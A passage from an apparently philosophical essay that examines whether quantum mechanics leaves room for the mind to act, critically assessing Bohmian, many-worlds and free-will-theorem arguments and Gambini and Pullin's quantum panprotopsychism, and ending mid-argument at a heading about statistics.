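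Allori and Bricmont use the theory to argue that we learn nothing special about freedom or consciousness from quantum mechanics, since we can account for all the phenomena without chance or observers. They add that chance would not help anyway. If an author had a 40 per cent chance of writing this sentence and a 60 per cent chance of writing another, they argue, the author would not control which one appeared, because the laws govern the result. That is a good reply to someone who equates freedom with randomness. But probabilistic laws do not determine which sentence appears, and an interactionist thinks the author does. Allori and Bricmont acknowledge that some defenders of free will deny that people are just machines obeying laws.

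De Broglie–Bohm theory also doesn't explain experience. *On the distinction between beables and qualia* (2025) raises the possibility of a world in which the theory is correct about every particle but nobody feels anything.

### Bohm's active information

Bohm himself thought that his theory had a place for the mind. When he rewrote the Schrödinger equation in terms of particles, he found the familiar energies of classical physics and one extra term, the quantum potential:

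Q = −(ħ²/2m) (∇²R)/R

Here R is the size of the wave at each point, and ∇²R measures how sharply R curves. Because R appears in both the numerator and the denominator, doubling the wave everywhere leaves Q unchanged, so the particle's motion depends on the wave's form and not on its strength.

Bohm called this influence active information. The wave's form reflects the surroundings, such as the slits in a screen, and the particle moves accordingly. Pylkkänen (2019), in *Quantum Theory and the Place of Mind in the Causal Order*, compares this to reading a newspaper, where the reader takes in the form that light carries from the page, not the paper itself. Bohm saw a "primitive mind-like quality" in the way particles respond to form, though he thought it obvious that an electron is not conscious.

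Bohm and his colleague Basil Hiley extended the theory to the human mind by adding further fields. Just as the wave informs the particle, a "super-quantum" field might inform the wave, a higher field might inform the super-quantum field, and so on. Pylkkänen suggests that the information in our mental states belongs to this hierarchy and could act down through it on particles in the brain. He concludes that we must either abandon causal closure or widen the meaning of "physical" to include information.

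This proposal does not need chance, because a hierarchy of fields could be as deterministic as the original theory. But it depends entirely on the added fields. In the usual form of the theory, the wave always obeys the Schrödinger equation, and a field that acted on the wave would break that rule. No experiment has shown that such a field exists. Even if one did, and information had the causal role that Bohm's scheme gives it, the feeling of pain might not matter. A field could carry the information that the dish is hot, and make the cook put it down, without the heat hurting, so it would take a further argument to show that pain has a causal role.

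### Many worlds

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the Schrödinger equation always holds and needs no additions. On this reading, the sum of "left, pointer at L" and "right, pointer at R" describes reality after the measurement. Both results occur, and in each branch, or world, a copy of the experimenter sees one spot. Decoherence keeps the branches from noticeably affecting each other. The equation determines the whole collection of worlds, but nothing fixes whether the result is left or right, because it is both.

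A non-physical cause therefore cannot make one result happen instead of the other. It could change the amplitudes of the branches, but only by violating the Schrödinger equation, or it could choose which branch the person experiences. Brownstein sketches something similar for a world containing many sets of Bohmian particles, in which a person's qualia follow one set. The mind would then select what the person experienced without moving any matter, so the pain would still not lower the cook's arm.

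Gisin rejects the many-worlds interpretation because he thinks it is incompatible with free will, and he is more certain that he has free will than he is of anything in physics. In Newtonian physics, he says, the will could have exerted a slight force, and in textbook quantum mechanics it could shift probabilities. In many worlds it would have to act on an enormous number of situations at once, and an influence that had the intended effect in one would have random effects in most of the others. If the person splits along with the worlds, they make every choice and so never really choose.

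Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, replies that people do not make every conceivable choice. Suppose Alice is deciding between coffee and tea, and her state is about to become

a |coffee⟩ + b |tea⟩

If Alice wants only coffee, b is zero and there is no world in which she has tea. If she is torn, she has coffee in some worlds and tea in others, and in each she acts on a wish she had. In practice b would rarely be exactly zero, so in some worlds, with very small amplitudes, Alice would do what she did not want to do. But the reply works well enough for a compatibilist, who thinks a free act is one that comes from the person's own wishes, even if those wishes were determined. Gisin's appeal to experience does not refute the reply, because Alice would have the same feeling of deciding in every world.

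Stoica also offers an idea closer to what Gisin wants, that the initial conditions of the universe may be partly blank and people fill them in by choosing. The laws would then hold exactly, and a choice made today would settle a detail of the distant past. This creates an opening, but the opening doesn't come from many worlds. Stoica says the same idea would work for de Broglie–Bohm theory, and he treats it as a metaphysical addition that no experiment could detect.

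### The free will theorem

Gambini and Pullin, whose reading of quantum theory is based on states and events, think the deterministic interpretations are no longer serious competitors. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, they call them "minoritarian" and write that theorems like that of the mathematicians John Conway and Simon Kochen "show conclusively the random character of quantum theory". The number of people who hold a view is weak evidence about it, so their case has to rest mainly on such theorems. A later paper, *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), again relies on indeterminism to argue that purely phenomenal sources could have physical effects.

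Conway and Kochen (2008), in *The Strong Free Will Theorem*, consider particles of spin 1. Unlike the electron, these have three possible results in any direction: 1, 0 and −1. Squaring the result leaves 1 or 0. The theorem has three assumptions:

- **SPIN:** if an experimenter measures the squared spin in three perpendicular directions, two of the results are 1 and one is 0.
- **TWIN:** physicists can prepare two entangled particles that give the same answer whenever experimenters measure them in the same direction.
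- **MIN:** if the two measurements are so far apart that light could not travel from one to the other in time, each experimenter can choose directions freely, and the choice makes no difference to the other particle's answer.

Suppose the past fixes the results that experimenters A and B will get when they measure their particles. B can choose among 33 directions, so there must be a fixed result for each. By MIN, these results cannot depend on what A measures. By TWIN, they must match the results for A's particle in any direction both experimenters might measure. SPIN then requires B's results to include exactly one 0 in every perpendicular triple. No set of results can meet this requirement, because any attempt to assign them gives 0 to two perpendicular directions. So the past does not fix the results. Conway and Kochen conclude that if experimenters have free will, particles have their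 own small share of it.

The proof is sound, but de Broglie–Bohm theory does not satisfy MIN. In that theory each particle's velocity depends on where all the others are, so B's particle can give a different answer if A turns a distant magnet. Conway and Kochen accept that determinism is logically consistent. They object that distant events have no absolute order in relativity, so such an influence would run backwards in time for some observers. They conclude that no relativistic version of Bohm's theory can exist. Defenders of the theory can answer that distant events do have a real order, which no experiment reveals. This is a serious drawback, and *The Pilot-Wave Perspective on Spin* admits that the theory will be hard to reconcile with relativity, but it does not prove the theory false.

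Later versions change the assumptions. *Born's Rule, EPR, and the Free Will Theorem* (2017) replaces MIN with an axiom taken from relativity, and Kochen's *On the Free Will Theorem* (2022) no longer needs the experimenters' free will. But de Broglie–Bohm theory reproduces the quantum predictions for these spin measurements, so any theorem that excludes it must assume something beyond those predictions. *Constraints on determinism* (2014) restates the theorem as a contradiction between determinism, the independence of distant results, free choice of measurements and the observed facts. We can avoid the contradiction by giving up any of the first three. Gerard 't Hooft gives up free choice. According to *Indeterminism and Undecidability* (2020), the hidden state in his theory also determines what the experimenters measure.

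Many worlds avoids the theorem in another way. The theorem concerns whether the past fixes the result of a measurement, and it assumes that each measurement has only one. Under many worlds, all the results occur, so there is no single result for the past to fix. Gisin makes the same point about John Bell's earlier argument that quantum correlations are non-local, which also assumes definite results.

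Goldstein, Tausk and colleagues (2009), in *What Does the Free Will Theorem Actually Prove?*, argue that the result was not new, since Bell's work had already ruled out deterministic theories that satisfy MIN. They also reject Conway and Kochen's further claim that theories involving chance fail too. Conway and Kochen had reasoned that drawing all the random numbers in advance would turn a theory of chance into a deterministic one. But which random numbers apply would depend on both experimenters' choices, so the converted theory would break MIN even if the original did not. Ordinary quantum probabilities, for example, survive because A's particle gives each of its three possible answers with probability 1/3, whatever B measures.

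Conway and Kochen's theorem is compatible with pure chance but does not establish it. They deny that "mere randomness" explains what the particles do, so it is odd to cite them as support for the randomness of quantum theory.

### Defending an interpretation first

Anyone who argues that quantum mechanics leaves room for the mind must therefore first defend an indeterministic interpretation. Experiments cannot currently settle the matter, because textbook collapse, de Broglie–Bohm theory and many worlds predict the same results. They could argue that the influences between distant particles in Bohm's theory are unacceptable, or that many worlds cannot explain what a probability of 1/2 means when both results are certain to occur. These arguments are reasonable and have nothing to do with the mind. Gisin's argument against many worlds, however, starts from the belief that we choose freely.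 Someone who adopts an indeterministic interpretation for that reason cannot then cite the physics as independent evidence that the mind has room to act.

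## Gambini and Pullin's theory of states and events

Rodolfo Gambini, in Montevideo, and Jorge Pullin, at Louisiana State University, both do research on quantum gravity. In their theory of mind, they assume that quantum outcomes are open and offer an account of what might settle them. They begin with matter, whereas interactionists usually begin with a mind and look for a place where it could act on matter. Gambini and Pullin argue that matter has an inner side that physics does not describe, and that experience belongs to this inner side, so a pain does not act on the brain from outside.

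Gambini and Pullin call their theory quantum panprotopsychism. Panpsychists hold that basic physical entities have minds or mind-like features, while panprotopsychists hold, more cautiously, that these entities have inner features that are not mental but produce experience when arranged in the right way.

### What the equations leave out

Physicists describe how strongly a mass resists acceleration and attracts other masses, but not what mass is apart from these effects. In the 1920s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that all of physics similarly describes how events are causally related, but not what they are like in themselves. We do know what some events are like, because our own experiences are among the events in our brains. Russell suggested that the events physicists describe from outside might be continuous with our experiences. Philosophers call theories of this type Russellian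 monism.

Gambini and Pullin also draw on the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. Suppose an astronomer records a planet's position in the sky each night. The records fit a curve described by Kepler's laws, and a theorist can derive the same curve from Newton's laws. In van Fraassen's account, the theory's success consists in a match between two pieces of mathematics, the derived curve and the curve that fits the records. The planet is whatever the astronomer was pointing at, and it does not have to be mathematical itself. Gambini and Pullin think the physicist Max Tegmark overlooks this when he proposes that physical reality is a mathematical structure.

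In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) call their position regularism, the view that physical laws hold without exception but are not all there is. They find the same idea in Stephen Hawking, who asked what "breathes fire into the equations" and makes a universe for them to describe. Regularism rules out a mind like the one Descartes imagined, which would move matter in ways the laws do not allow.

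The argument does not show that the inner side of matter has anything to do with experience. The inner natures that physics leaves out could be nothing like feelings, or there could be no inner natures at all. The only matter we know from the inside is the brain, which is very unusual. Gambini and Pullin think it "natural to assume" that what we find there is widespread. This assumption is attractive because it gives experience a place in nature without adding a second kind of substance, but it remains a conjecture.

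They also claim that if physics were classical, regularism would amount to physicalism, since the past would settle everything and the inner side would have no causal role. This is doubtful. Suppose the cook's pain is the inner nature of the process that a physiologist describes as activity in certain nerve cells. Then the pain helps to lower the arm even in a deterministic world, because the effects the physiologist describes are the pain's effects. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point about panpsychism in a passage that Gambini and Pullin quote. A Russellian can therefore avoid epiphenomenalism without quantum chance. Gambini and Pullin need it because they want experience to settle things that the physical facts leave unsettled, including free choices.

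### Systems, states and events

Panpsychists usually attribute mind-like features to particles such as quarks and photons. Gambini and Pullin think quantum mechanics instead points to systems in certain states, and the events they produce, as the basic entities. Hydrogen is a system. They call a particular hydrogen atom in an excited state an object. The atom's state gives the probability that it will emit a photon and make a detector click, and the click is an event. A dot on a photographic plate is another event. It forms when an arriving particle breaks up silver bromide in the coating, setting off a cascade that gathers millions of silver atoms at one spot.

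A particle by itself is a poor candidate for an inner life. An electron in the state "up" has a definite vertical spin but no definite horizontal one, and nothing distinguishes it from any other electron in the same state. Russell's solution was to treat an object as a chain of causally connected events. Gambini and Pullin reply in *Event ontology in quantum mechanics and downward causation* (2016) that an atom would then not be an object until it interacted with something. They therefore count states as basic, along with events. A state is a disposition to produce certain events with certain probabilities, and it exists between events.

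The difference between mental and physical events is then one of access. A physiologist can observe an event in the cook's brain from outside, while the cook experiences the same event as a sensation of heat.

Closer to Truth's *Gambini and Pullin's Quantum Panprotopsychism* quotes their claim that the theory rests on principles that "do not require a particular interpretation" of quantum mechanics. But the theory needs events, and Gambini and Pullin wrote in 2016 that events could not be the basis of a realistic picture without a criterion for when they happen that does not mention measurement. This is the measurement problem again. They discussed three interpretations that might supply a criterion:

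- many worlds;
- modal interpretations, on which a system can have a definite property even when its state does not make that property certain;
- the Montevideo interpretation, which they developed themselves.

Different interpretations of quantum mechanics lead to different notions of an event. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible dot appears in some branch, so an inner cause cannot select one dot over another. An interpretation can therefore allow events without leaving their outcomes open.

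In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, Gambini says the theory is also neutral on whether a quantum state is something real or only represents an observer's knowledge. If it only represents knowledge, it is hard to see how states could have an inner side. Two observers with different information would assign different states to the same system, and it is unclear which state would correspond to what the system feels. Gambini answers that, on this reading, the state would summarise what can be predicted about a reality that may go beyond it. This preserves the idea of an inner side but weakens the reason for connecting it with quantum states in particular.

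### Why one copy is not enough

Gambini and Pullin see a resemblance between quantum states and emotions or intentions. A quantum state disposes a system to produce events, much as an intention disposes a person to act. Other people cannot observe an intention directly, and nobody can discover a quantum state from a single copy of the system.

Suppose a physicist measures the vertical spin of one electron in an unknown state and gets the result "up". This rules out only the state "down", because every other state can give "up". The measurement leaves the electron in the state "up", whatever state it was in before, so measuring it again reveals nothing more about the original state. To work out that state, the physicist needs many electrons prepared in the same way, and has to measure some vertically and others in other directions.

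The physicist cannot get round this by copying the electron. The reason is that quantum evolution is linear. Suppose a machine could copy "up" and "down" correctly, turning a blank electron into a second "up" or a second "down". The state "left" is a sum of the two:

|left⟩ = (1/√2) |up⟩ + (1/√2) |down⟩

Because of linearity, the machine would turn "left" and a blank into

(1/√2) |up⟩|up⟩ + (1/√2) |down⟩|down⟩

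But two electrons that are both in the state "left" would be in the state

|left⟩|left⟩ = ½ (|up⟩|up⟩ + |up⟩|down⟩ + |down⟩|up⟩ + |down⟩|down⟩)

The machine has made an entangled pair instead of a copy. No process can copy every unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. Gambini and Pullin conclude that outsiders cannot fully access mental states if these are the inner side of quantum states.

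The resemblance is limited, though. A physicist who has just prepared an electron in the state "up" knows everything about it that quantum theory describes. A doctor who pricks a patient's finger and knows exactly which nerves will fire does not learn from this what the prick feels like. The patient knows what it feels like without measuring anything, and quantum theory has nothing that corresponds to a system knowing its own state.

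### Whitehead's prehensions

Gambini and Pullin borrow from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who made events the basic units of nature, to describe the inner side of a state. Whitehead wanted an account of experience that would also apply far below the human level, so he could not define a subject as something that knows. He used "prehension" for a subject's taking account of something, whether or not this involves knowledge. A prehension has three elements: the occasion of experience, the thing that provokes it, and the emotional tone with which it happens.

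For Gambini and Pullin, a subject is the inner side of a system in a certain state, and it lasts from the event that prepares the state to the event that the state produces. Suppose a silver atom with unknown spin enters a magnet that sends "up" atoms along a higher path and "down" atoms along a lower one, which has a detector on it. If the detector does not click, the atom is on the higher path and its state is now "up". Physicists call this preparing a state. Gambini and Pullin hold that a new quality, which they call a proto-perception, begins with the new state. Later the atom hits a photographic plate and produces a dot, which ends that state. They call the selection of that dot a proto-volition.

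Gambini and Pullin hold that the subject at the moment of choice is larger than a single particle. When an electron hits a photographic plate, they identify the subject with the state of the electron coupled to the plate's silver bromide. Decoherence first removes the observable interference between the possible dots on the plate. Then one dot becomes actual, and the emotional tone reaches its peak.

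In a person, the brain would take the place of the plate. Some entangled quantum system, perhaps the Posner molecules proposed by the physicist Matthew Fisher, would interact with the nerve cells. The cook feels the heat when the cells change the system's state, and decides to put the dish down when the system makes certain cells fire. Since a prehension lasts for some time, Gambini and Pullin think it also fits how we hear a melody, where earlier notes still seem present when a new one sounds.

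In the example of the silver atom, the new feeling should begin with an event, but the atom's state changed because the detector on the lower path did not click. A more serious difficulty is that the physics does not distinguish perceiving from choosing. If a measurement leaves the atom intact, the same event ends one state and prepares the next, so it would be a volition of the old subject and a perception of the new one. Gambini and Pullin distinguish the two by whether the quantum system produces a change or undergoes one, but every interaction involves both. Nothing in the behaviour of silver atoms requires the words "perception" and "volition", which come from human life.

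### The argument for openness

Their case that experience can affect the physical world has four steps:

1. The laws of quantum mechanics hold without exception, but they fix only the probabilities of events.
2. When one of the possible events happens, no physical cause determines that it is this one.
3. The physical description does not exhaust what there is, so causes may exist that it leaves out, including phenomenal ones.
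4. A phenomenal cause may therefore settle which event happens, and no law is broken if the probabilities stay the same.

The second step is true only if quantum outcomes are a matter of chance, as they are in textbook collapse but not in pilot-wave theory. The third step depends on regularism. Physicalists object by appealing to probabilistic closure, which Gambini and Pullin call circular. Even if Gambini and Pullin are right, the four steps show only that quantum mechanics does not exclude phenomenal causes, and give no reason to think there are any.

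Gambini and Pullin use evolution to argue that experience affects what animals do. James had argued that pleasures and pains must have effects because they match what is good and bad for animals, and Gambini and Pullin apply similar reasoning to perception. We see solid objects arranged around us rather than loose patches of colour, and an animal that perceives its surroundings this way is better at finding prey. They argue that natural selection could have produced such organised experience only if experience affects behaviour. As an example of animals' abilities, they cite a 1995 experiment by Shigeru Watanabe and colleagues in which pigeons learned to tell paintings by Picasso from paintings by Monet. The birds then treated works by Braque and Matisse like Picassos, and works by Renoir like Monets.

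But the experimenters observed only how the pigeons responded. Those responses show that a pigeon's brain can sort paintings by style, and selection could favour that ability whatever the sorting feels like. Physicalists and epiphenomenalists can both reply, as they can to James's argument, that selection acted on the brain. To answer them, Gambini and Pullin would need an example of behaviour that the nervous system could not produce without help from experience.

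Gambini and Pullin also need to explain how people differ from electrons. They say that an electron's choices are merely random while a person's can follow reasons and values, yet they treat both as the same kind of process. They compare a series of outcomes to English text, in which each letter has a typical frequency and the words still have meaning, but this comparison does not explain where the meaning in a series of brain events comes from. They acknowledge that freedom would have to involve some ethical or aesthetic orientation accessible to consciousness, but they offer no theory of it.

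### The combination problem

The main objection to panpsychism is the combination problem, the difficulty of explaining how the simple inner features of basic physical things, if they have any, could make up a human mind. James stated it in *The Principles of Psychology*, where he concluded that "private minds do not agglomerate into a higher compound mind". He argued that however closely we pack a hundred feelings together, each remains the feeling it was, shut off from the others. A feeling belonging to the whole group would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and we could never have deduced it from the rest.

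Chalmers divides the problem into three. The subject problem is how a group of small subjects could produce one large one. He points out that any group of subjects could apparently exist without making up a further subject. The quality problem is how a few basic qualities could produce all the colours, sounds and smells we experience. He calls one version the palette problem, because physics has few basic properties and so seems to supply few basic paints. The structure problem is why experience is organised so differently from the brain. A patch of red looks smooth, for example, although the brain consists of separate cells.

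Gambini and Pullin think that all three questions assume classical physics. In classical mechanics, 6N numbers completely describe N particles, three for each particle's position and three for its velocity. Any property of the whole, such as its total energy, follows from these numbers and the forces between the particles. If minds were built in the same way, a person's experience would follow from the experiences of the parts. In quantum mechanics, however, a whole can have definite properties when its parts do not.

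### Two spins in the singlet state

Their main example is a pair of electrons in the singlet state:

|S⟩ = (1/√2) |up⟩|down⟩ − (1/√2) |down⟩|up⟩

Each product lists the first electron's state first. If we measure both spins vertically, the result is either up-down or down-up. Each result has an amplitude of size 1/√2 and therefore a probability of 1/2. An up spin contributes ½ħ to the total vertical spin and a down spin contributes −½ħ, so the total is zero in both cases.

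To find out what happens horizontally, we replace "up" with (1/√2)(|left⟩ + |right⟩) and "down" with (1/√2)(|left⟩ − |right⟩). The terms with two lefts or two rights cancel, which leaves

|S⟩ = (1/√2) |right⟩|left⟩ − (1/√2) |left⟩|right⟩

The state has the same form as before, so the horizontal results are also always opposite and the total horizontal spin is zero. The same is true in every direction, which means the pair has a definite total spin of zero. But if we measure only one of the electrons, each result has a probability of 1/2 in every direction. An electron in a state of its own always has some direction in which the result is certain, so neither of these electrons has a state of its own.

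Changing the minus sign in the singlet to a plus sign gives a triplet state. The same substitution now cancels the mixed terms, leaving only two lefts or two rights:

| State of the pair | One electron alone | Both measured vertically | Both measured horizontally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlet | 50/50 in every direction | Always opposite | Always opposite |
| Triplet, with the plus sign | 50/50 in every direction | Always opposite | Always the same |

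The difference between the two states is a property of the pair, so an experimenter who has only one electron cannot tell which state the pair is in. Even two experimenters who each know everything about their own electron could not work it out without comparing results.

Gambini and Pullin are right about this, and it is a real departure from classical physics. They call it top-down causation because the state of the pair governs correlations that we cannot predict from the states of the parts. That term suggests more than the example shows. Neither experimenter can use the correlations to influence what the other sees. The pair also entered the singlet state through ordinary physical processes, which the Schrödinger equation describes. As Gambini and Pullin agree, we can derive the new properties mathematically from the same theory that describes the parts, so the pair has no power that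 is missing from the laws of physics.

### Why n spins need 2^n numbers

A state of two spins can contain four combinations: up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down. Each combination has its own amplitude, and each additional spin doubles the number of combinations, so a general state of n spins needs 2^n amplitudes. If the spins were not entangled, we could describe each one separately with two amplitudes, and 2n would be enough. Ten spins need 20 amplitudes without entanglement and 1,024 with it. For 300 entangled spins, the number of amplitudes exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

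Gambini and Pullin answer the palette problem by arguing that a few kinds of particle can form an exponentially large number of entangled states, each of which could have its own quality. They give a similar answer to the question about the smooth patch of red. If only the whole has definite properties, its experience does not have to be grainy just because it has many parts.

But classical systems do not lack variety either. A row of n coins has 2^n arrangements of heads and tails, and a brain with billions of nerve cells has far more possible patterns of activity than anyone could have experiences. Describing one arrangement of coins takes only n facts, whereas a single quantum state of n spins can involve all 2^n amplitudes. This difference is important for physics, but measuring the spins gives only n results, each up or down. More combinations would not be enough to solve the palette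 problem anyway, just as a painter with only black and white can mix any number of greys but never red. We would still need to know why one entangled state should feel like red and another like the smell of coffee, and counting the states does not tell us.

Gambini and Pullin admit that the structure of perception needs further explanation. If an entangled system keeps no trace of its parts, it is unclear why a visual field should have a left side and a right side. They suggest that evolution organised the interactions between the quantum system and the nerve cells, which would shape experience in useful ways. This seems reasonable if such a system exists, but the nerve cells would then explain most of the structure of perception.

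### Does lacking separate parts explain a feeling?

Gambini and Pullin answer the subject problem by proposing that subjects merge. Two spins that have never interacted are two subjects. If they become entangled, neither has its own state any longer, and one new subject replaces them.

This avoids James's objection, at least in part. James assumed that each of the hundred feelings survives inside the larger mind. The philosopher Sam Coleman has objected that a larger mind could not contain the points of view of smaller ones, because each point of view excludes the others. If the small subjects disappear, neither difficulty arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Panpsychism* makes a similar point about views on which human subjects are fundamental. These views do not need to explain how other subjects make up human ones, although they may face other problems about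 combination.

James also said that we could not deduce the new feeling from the old ones, and merging does not make that deduction possible. We can calculate the singlet state of two electrons from their earlier states and their interaction, but nobody can do the same for what the pair feels, if it feels anything. If the feeling of the whole follows from the inner features of the parts, Gambini and Pullin need to explain how. If it does not, they need laws connecting entangled states with feelings, which quantum theory does not contain. Chalmers had already proposed laws linking physical processes to experience that do not require entanglement.

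Gambini and Pullin concede that this kind of emergence "could not by itself explain" phenomenal properties. They think it helps only if there are already elementary phenomenal features. But they are not consistent about what these features are. In their 2024 paper in *Mind and Matter*, they prefer to say that the hidden nature of things is phenomenal in itself. In the paper on merging subjects, they share Russell's idea that it is neither physical nor phenomenal but gives rise to both.

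If the inner nature of an electron is already a simple feeling, the theory has to explain how feelings change when systems become entangled. If it is not a feeling, the theory has to explain how feelings arise from things that have none, which its defenders accuse physicalists of failing to do. Coleman argues in *Combination for Panpsychists* that panpsychism loses its advantage over physicalism if it also leaves a gap in our understanding of how minds arise. Entanglement gives a precise account of wholes that are not just collections of parts, but it does not explain how minds arise.

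### Where one subject ends and another begins

Merging also creates a new problem, because entanglement is very common. Gambini and Pullin note that interactions typically leave systems entangled, as with the electrons in an atom. Decoherence makes large objects behave as if they were separate, but it results from entanglement with passing particles. If entangled systems form one subject, decoherence should therefore enlarge a subject, not divide it. An entangled system in the cook's brain would soon be part of a subject that included the surrounding tissue, and then the air in the kitchen.

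Chalmers noticed this difficulty. In a passage reprinted in Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019), he considers the idea that human subjects are entangled wholes. He calls it more attractive than some earlier views, but warns that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics the entangled whole is the entire universe. He also doubts that the brain has the kind of stable entanglement required.

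Events could provide the boundaries. If a vertical measurement of one electron in a singlet pair gives "up", the other is then in the state "down", and each has its own state again. Whether this happens often enough, and in the right places, depends on when events occur. A theory of spontaneous collapse would settle that, but many worlds would not, because in it nothing ever breaks the entanglement. So Gambini and Pullin need a particular interpretation on this point, where they claim to need none.

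Entanglement also comes in degrees. Consider a pair in the state

a |up⟩|down⟩ − b |down⟩|up⟩

where a² + b² = 1. If b is zero, the electrons have separate states. If b is 0.01, the first electron comes out up in 9,999 trials out of 10,000, and the pair behaves almost exactly like two separate electrons. But its state is still not a product of two separate states, so by their rule it is a single subject. It seems strange that a difference too small for most experiments to detect should decide whether there is one subject or two. Gambini and Pullin could set a threshold, or say that being a single subject is also a matter of degree. The first answer would be arbitrary, and it is hard to understand what the second would mean for the subjects concerned.

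### The 2025 papers on persons and the universe

Gambini and Pullin (2025) apply the theory to persons in *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*. They define a person at a given time by the information stored in the brain's organisation, the person's present prehensions, and the agent who chooses between possibilities. Someone remains the same person if the later brain developed from the earlier one and the earlier prehensions and acts were also that person's. In physical terms, they replace the conditions on prehensions and acts with a continuous sequence of states in the entangled system.

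Gambini and Pullin think their theory solves a puzzle made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a machine scans a traveller and builds an exact replica elsewhere, but leaves the original alive. Both people remember the traveller's life, so they seem to have an equal claim to be the traveller. But they are two different people, so they cannot both be the traveller. Gambini and Pullin reply that the no-cloning theorem makes an exact replica impossible, and that teleporting a quantum state destroys the original. If a surgeon divided a brain between two bodies, the entangled system would either survive in one half or be destroyed.

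The reply works against an exact quantum copy, but Parfit's puzzle does not need one. If memories and character are stored in the connections between nerve cells, as the first of the three conditions suggests, a machine could copy them well enough for both people to remember the traveller's life. The theory would then imply that at most one of them is the traveller, because only one has the original entangled system. That is a possible answer, but it works only if such a system exists and matters more than memory does.

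Gambini and Pullin's account of self-consciousness hardly uses quantum mechanics. They say that children develop an idea of "me" through language and contact with others, and that a system of nerve cells might map the activity of other regions. They also discuss split-brain patients, who say they saw nothing when a light is flashed to the right hemisphere but still press a key with the left hand to report it. They conclude that several phenomenal processes can exist in one brain and that we are aware of only some as our own. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the only relevant subject is the entangled whole. There would have to be several entangled systems in the brain, and the theory does not explain what separates them or which one is the person.

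In *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, Gambini goes much further. He argues that mechanistic physics encouraged the belief that life has no meaning. He also argues that a universe with a phenomenal inner nature has consciousness at its centre. He connects this universe with the "What Is" of the ancient Greek philosopher Parmenides, a perfect and undivided reality, and suggests that mystics may contact a purely phenomenal realm.

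These conclusions do not follow from the theory. Even if every physical system has an inner side, nothing about entangled spins shows that the universe exists for the sake of conscious beings. The purely phenomenal realm even conflicts with the original idea that phenomenal features are the inner side of states and events that physicists can describe. Something that has no physical description but changes what people do is much closer to Descartes's soul. Gambini writes that the emotional tone of mystical states "merely adjusts the conditional probabilities" of behaviour. This is compatible with regularism only if the adjusted probabilities are the ones that quantum mechanics already gives for the person's physical state.

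### What would have to be found in the brain

Gambini and Pullin's theory requires a quantum system in the brain in addition to ordinary nerve signals. They consider associating experience with patterns of nerve activity alone as unfounded as thinking that a flock of birds has a collective will. The additional system would consist of many molecules or photons and would have to stay entangled over large regions of the brain. Nerve cells would have to be able to change its state, and it would have to be able to make them fire. Gambini and Pullin call the existence of such robust entangled states a necessary condition for the theory, and Gambini says that discovering them would make some form of Russellian panprotopsychism "extremely plausible".

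The requirements are hard to meet together, because the system must interact with nerve cells to have any effect, but interactions with a warm and crowded environment cause decoherence. Gambini and Pullin acknowledge Tegmark's estimate that entanglement in the brain would disappear much faster than nerve cells fire, and look to models such as Fisher's for a way around this problem.

Gambini and Pullin deserve credit for stating a condition that experiments could show is not met. But Gambini overestimates how much a positive result would prove. Engineers already build quantum computers in which many entangled particles interact with ordinary electronics that prepare and measure them. According to the theory, such a machine contains a subject with proto-perceptions and proto-volitions, yet physicists have not been persuaded that it feels anything. Finding similar states in the brain would show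 that the brain uses quantum physics. To support the claim about experience, researchers would also have to find that what people feel depends on the entangled system, for instance by disrupting its entanglement while leaving the nerve cells intact.

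## Can a mind choose outcomes without changing their probabilities?

Suppose researchers found the entangled system that Gambini and Pullin's theory requires, and found that one event in it determined what the cook's arm did. If the result is "left", certain nerve cells fire and the cook puts the hot dish down. If it is "right", the cook keeps carrying it. The system's quantum state gives each result a probability of 1/2. If the pain makes "left" more likely than that, the Born rule is false for this event. If the pain leaves the probability at 1/2, the cook puts the dish down just as often as someone who feels nothing, and it is hard to see what the pain contributed.

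*Quantum Indeterminism, Free Will, and Self-Causation* (Masi, 2023) traces the idea of linking free will to quantum chance back to the 1920s, when Arthur Eddington, Arthur Compton and Pascual Jordan speculated about it. Jordan thought that living things amplify single quantum events, which would let the will act through them. In lectures published in 1951, Erwin Schrödinger replied that quantum laws leave the single event open but fix the statistics of many such events. A will that altered those statistics would break the laws of quantum mechanics, just as a will that pushed a planet out of its orbit would break Newton's. Schrödinger also thought that chance was a poor model of character, because a person who meets the same moral situation twice usually acts the same way.

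In 1996 the philosopher Barry Loewer adapted a familiar argument against free will. In a deterministic world, our actions follow from the distant past and the laws of nature. We control neither of these, so we seem not to control our actions. Loewer argued that indeterministic quantum mechanics does not help, because the past and the laws then fix the probabilities of our actions, and by the same reasoning we do not control those probabilities. If we have any freedom, it must lie in which of the possible actions happens.

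### How visible a small push would be

An experimenter who repeats a fifty-fifty event 10,000 times should get about 5,000 lefts. The number varies from run to run, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is

√(10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 50

If a quantum event has an even chance of going left or right, about two in three runs of 10,000 events will give between 4,950 and 5,050 lefts. If a mind raised the probability of left to 52 per cent, the expected number would be 5,200, which is four standard deviations above 5,000. Chance alone gives a number that high about once in 30,000 runs. With a million events, the same change in probability would shift the expected number by forty standard deviations. Some researchers have looked for biases of this kind in laboratory devices, but nobody has counted quantum events in a brain that was making a decision.

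Derk Pereboom argued in 2001 that a mind that never disturbed the statistics would be just as puzzling. He was criticizing agent causation, the view that a person causes a free action without being caused to do so. Suppose the physical part of a certain kind of action has a probability of 0.32 on each occasion. Over 10,000 occasions, the laws predict about 3,200 such actions, with a standard deviation of 47. But the agent decides each time, for reasons that apparently have nothing to do with that probability. If the decisions still added up to about 3,200 in run after run, Pereboom thinks it would be a "wild coincidence" that nobody should believe in.

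### Do the statistics bind the agent?

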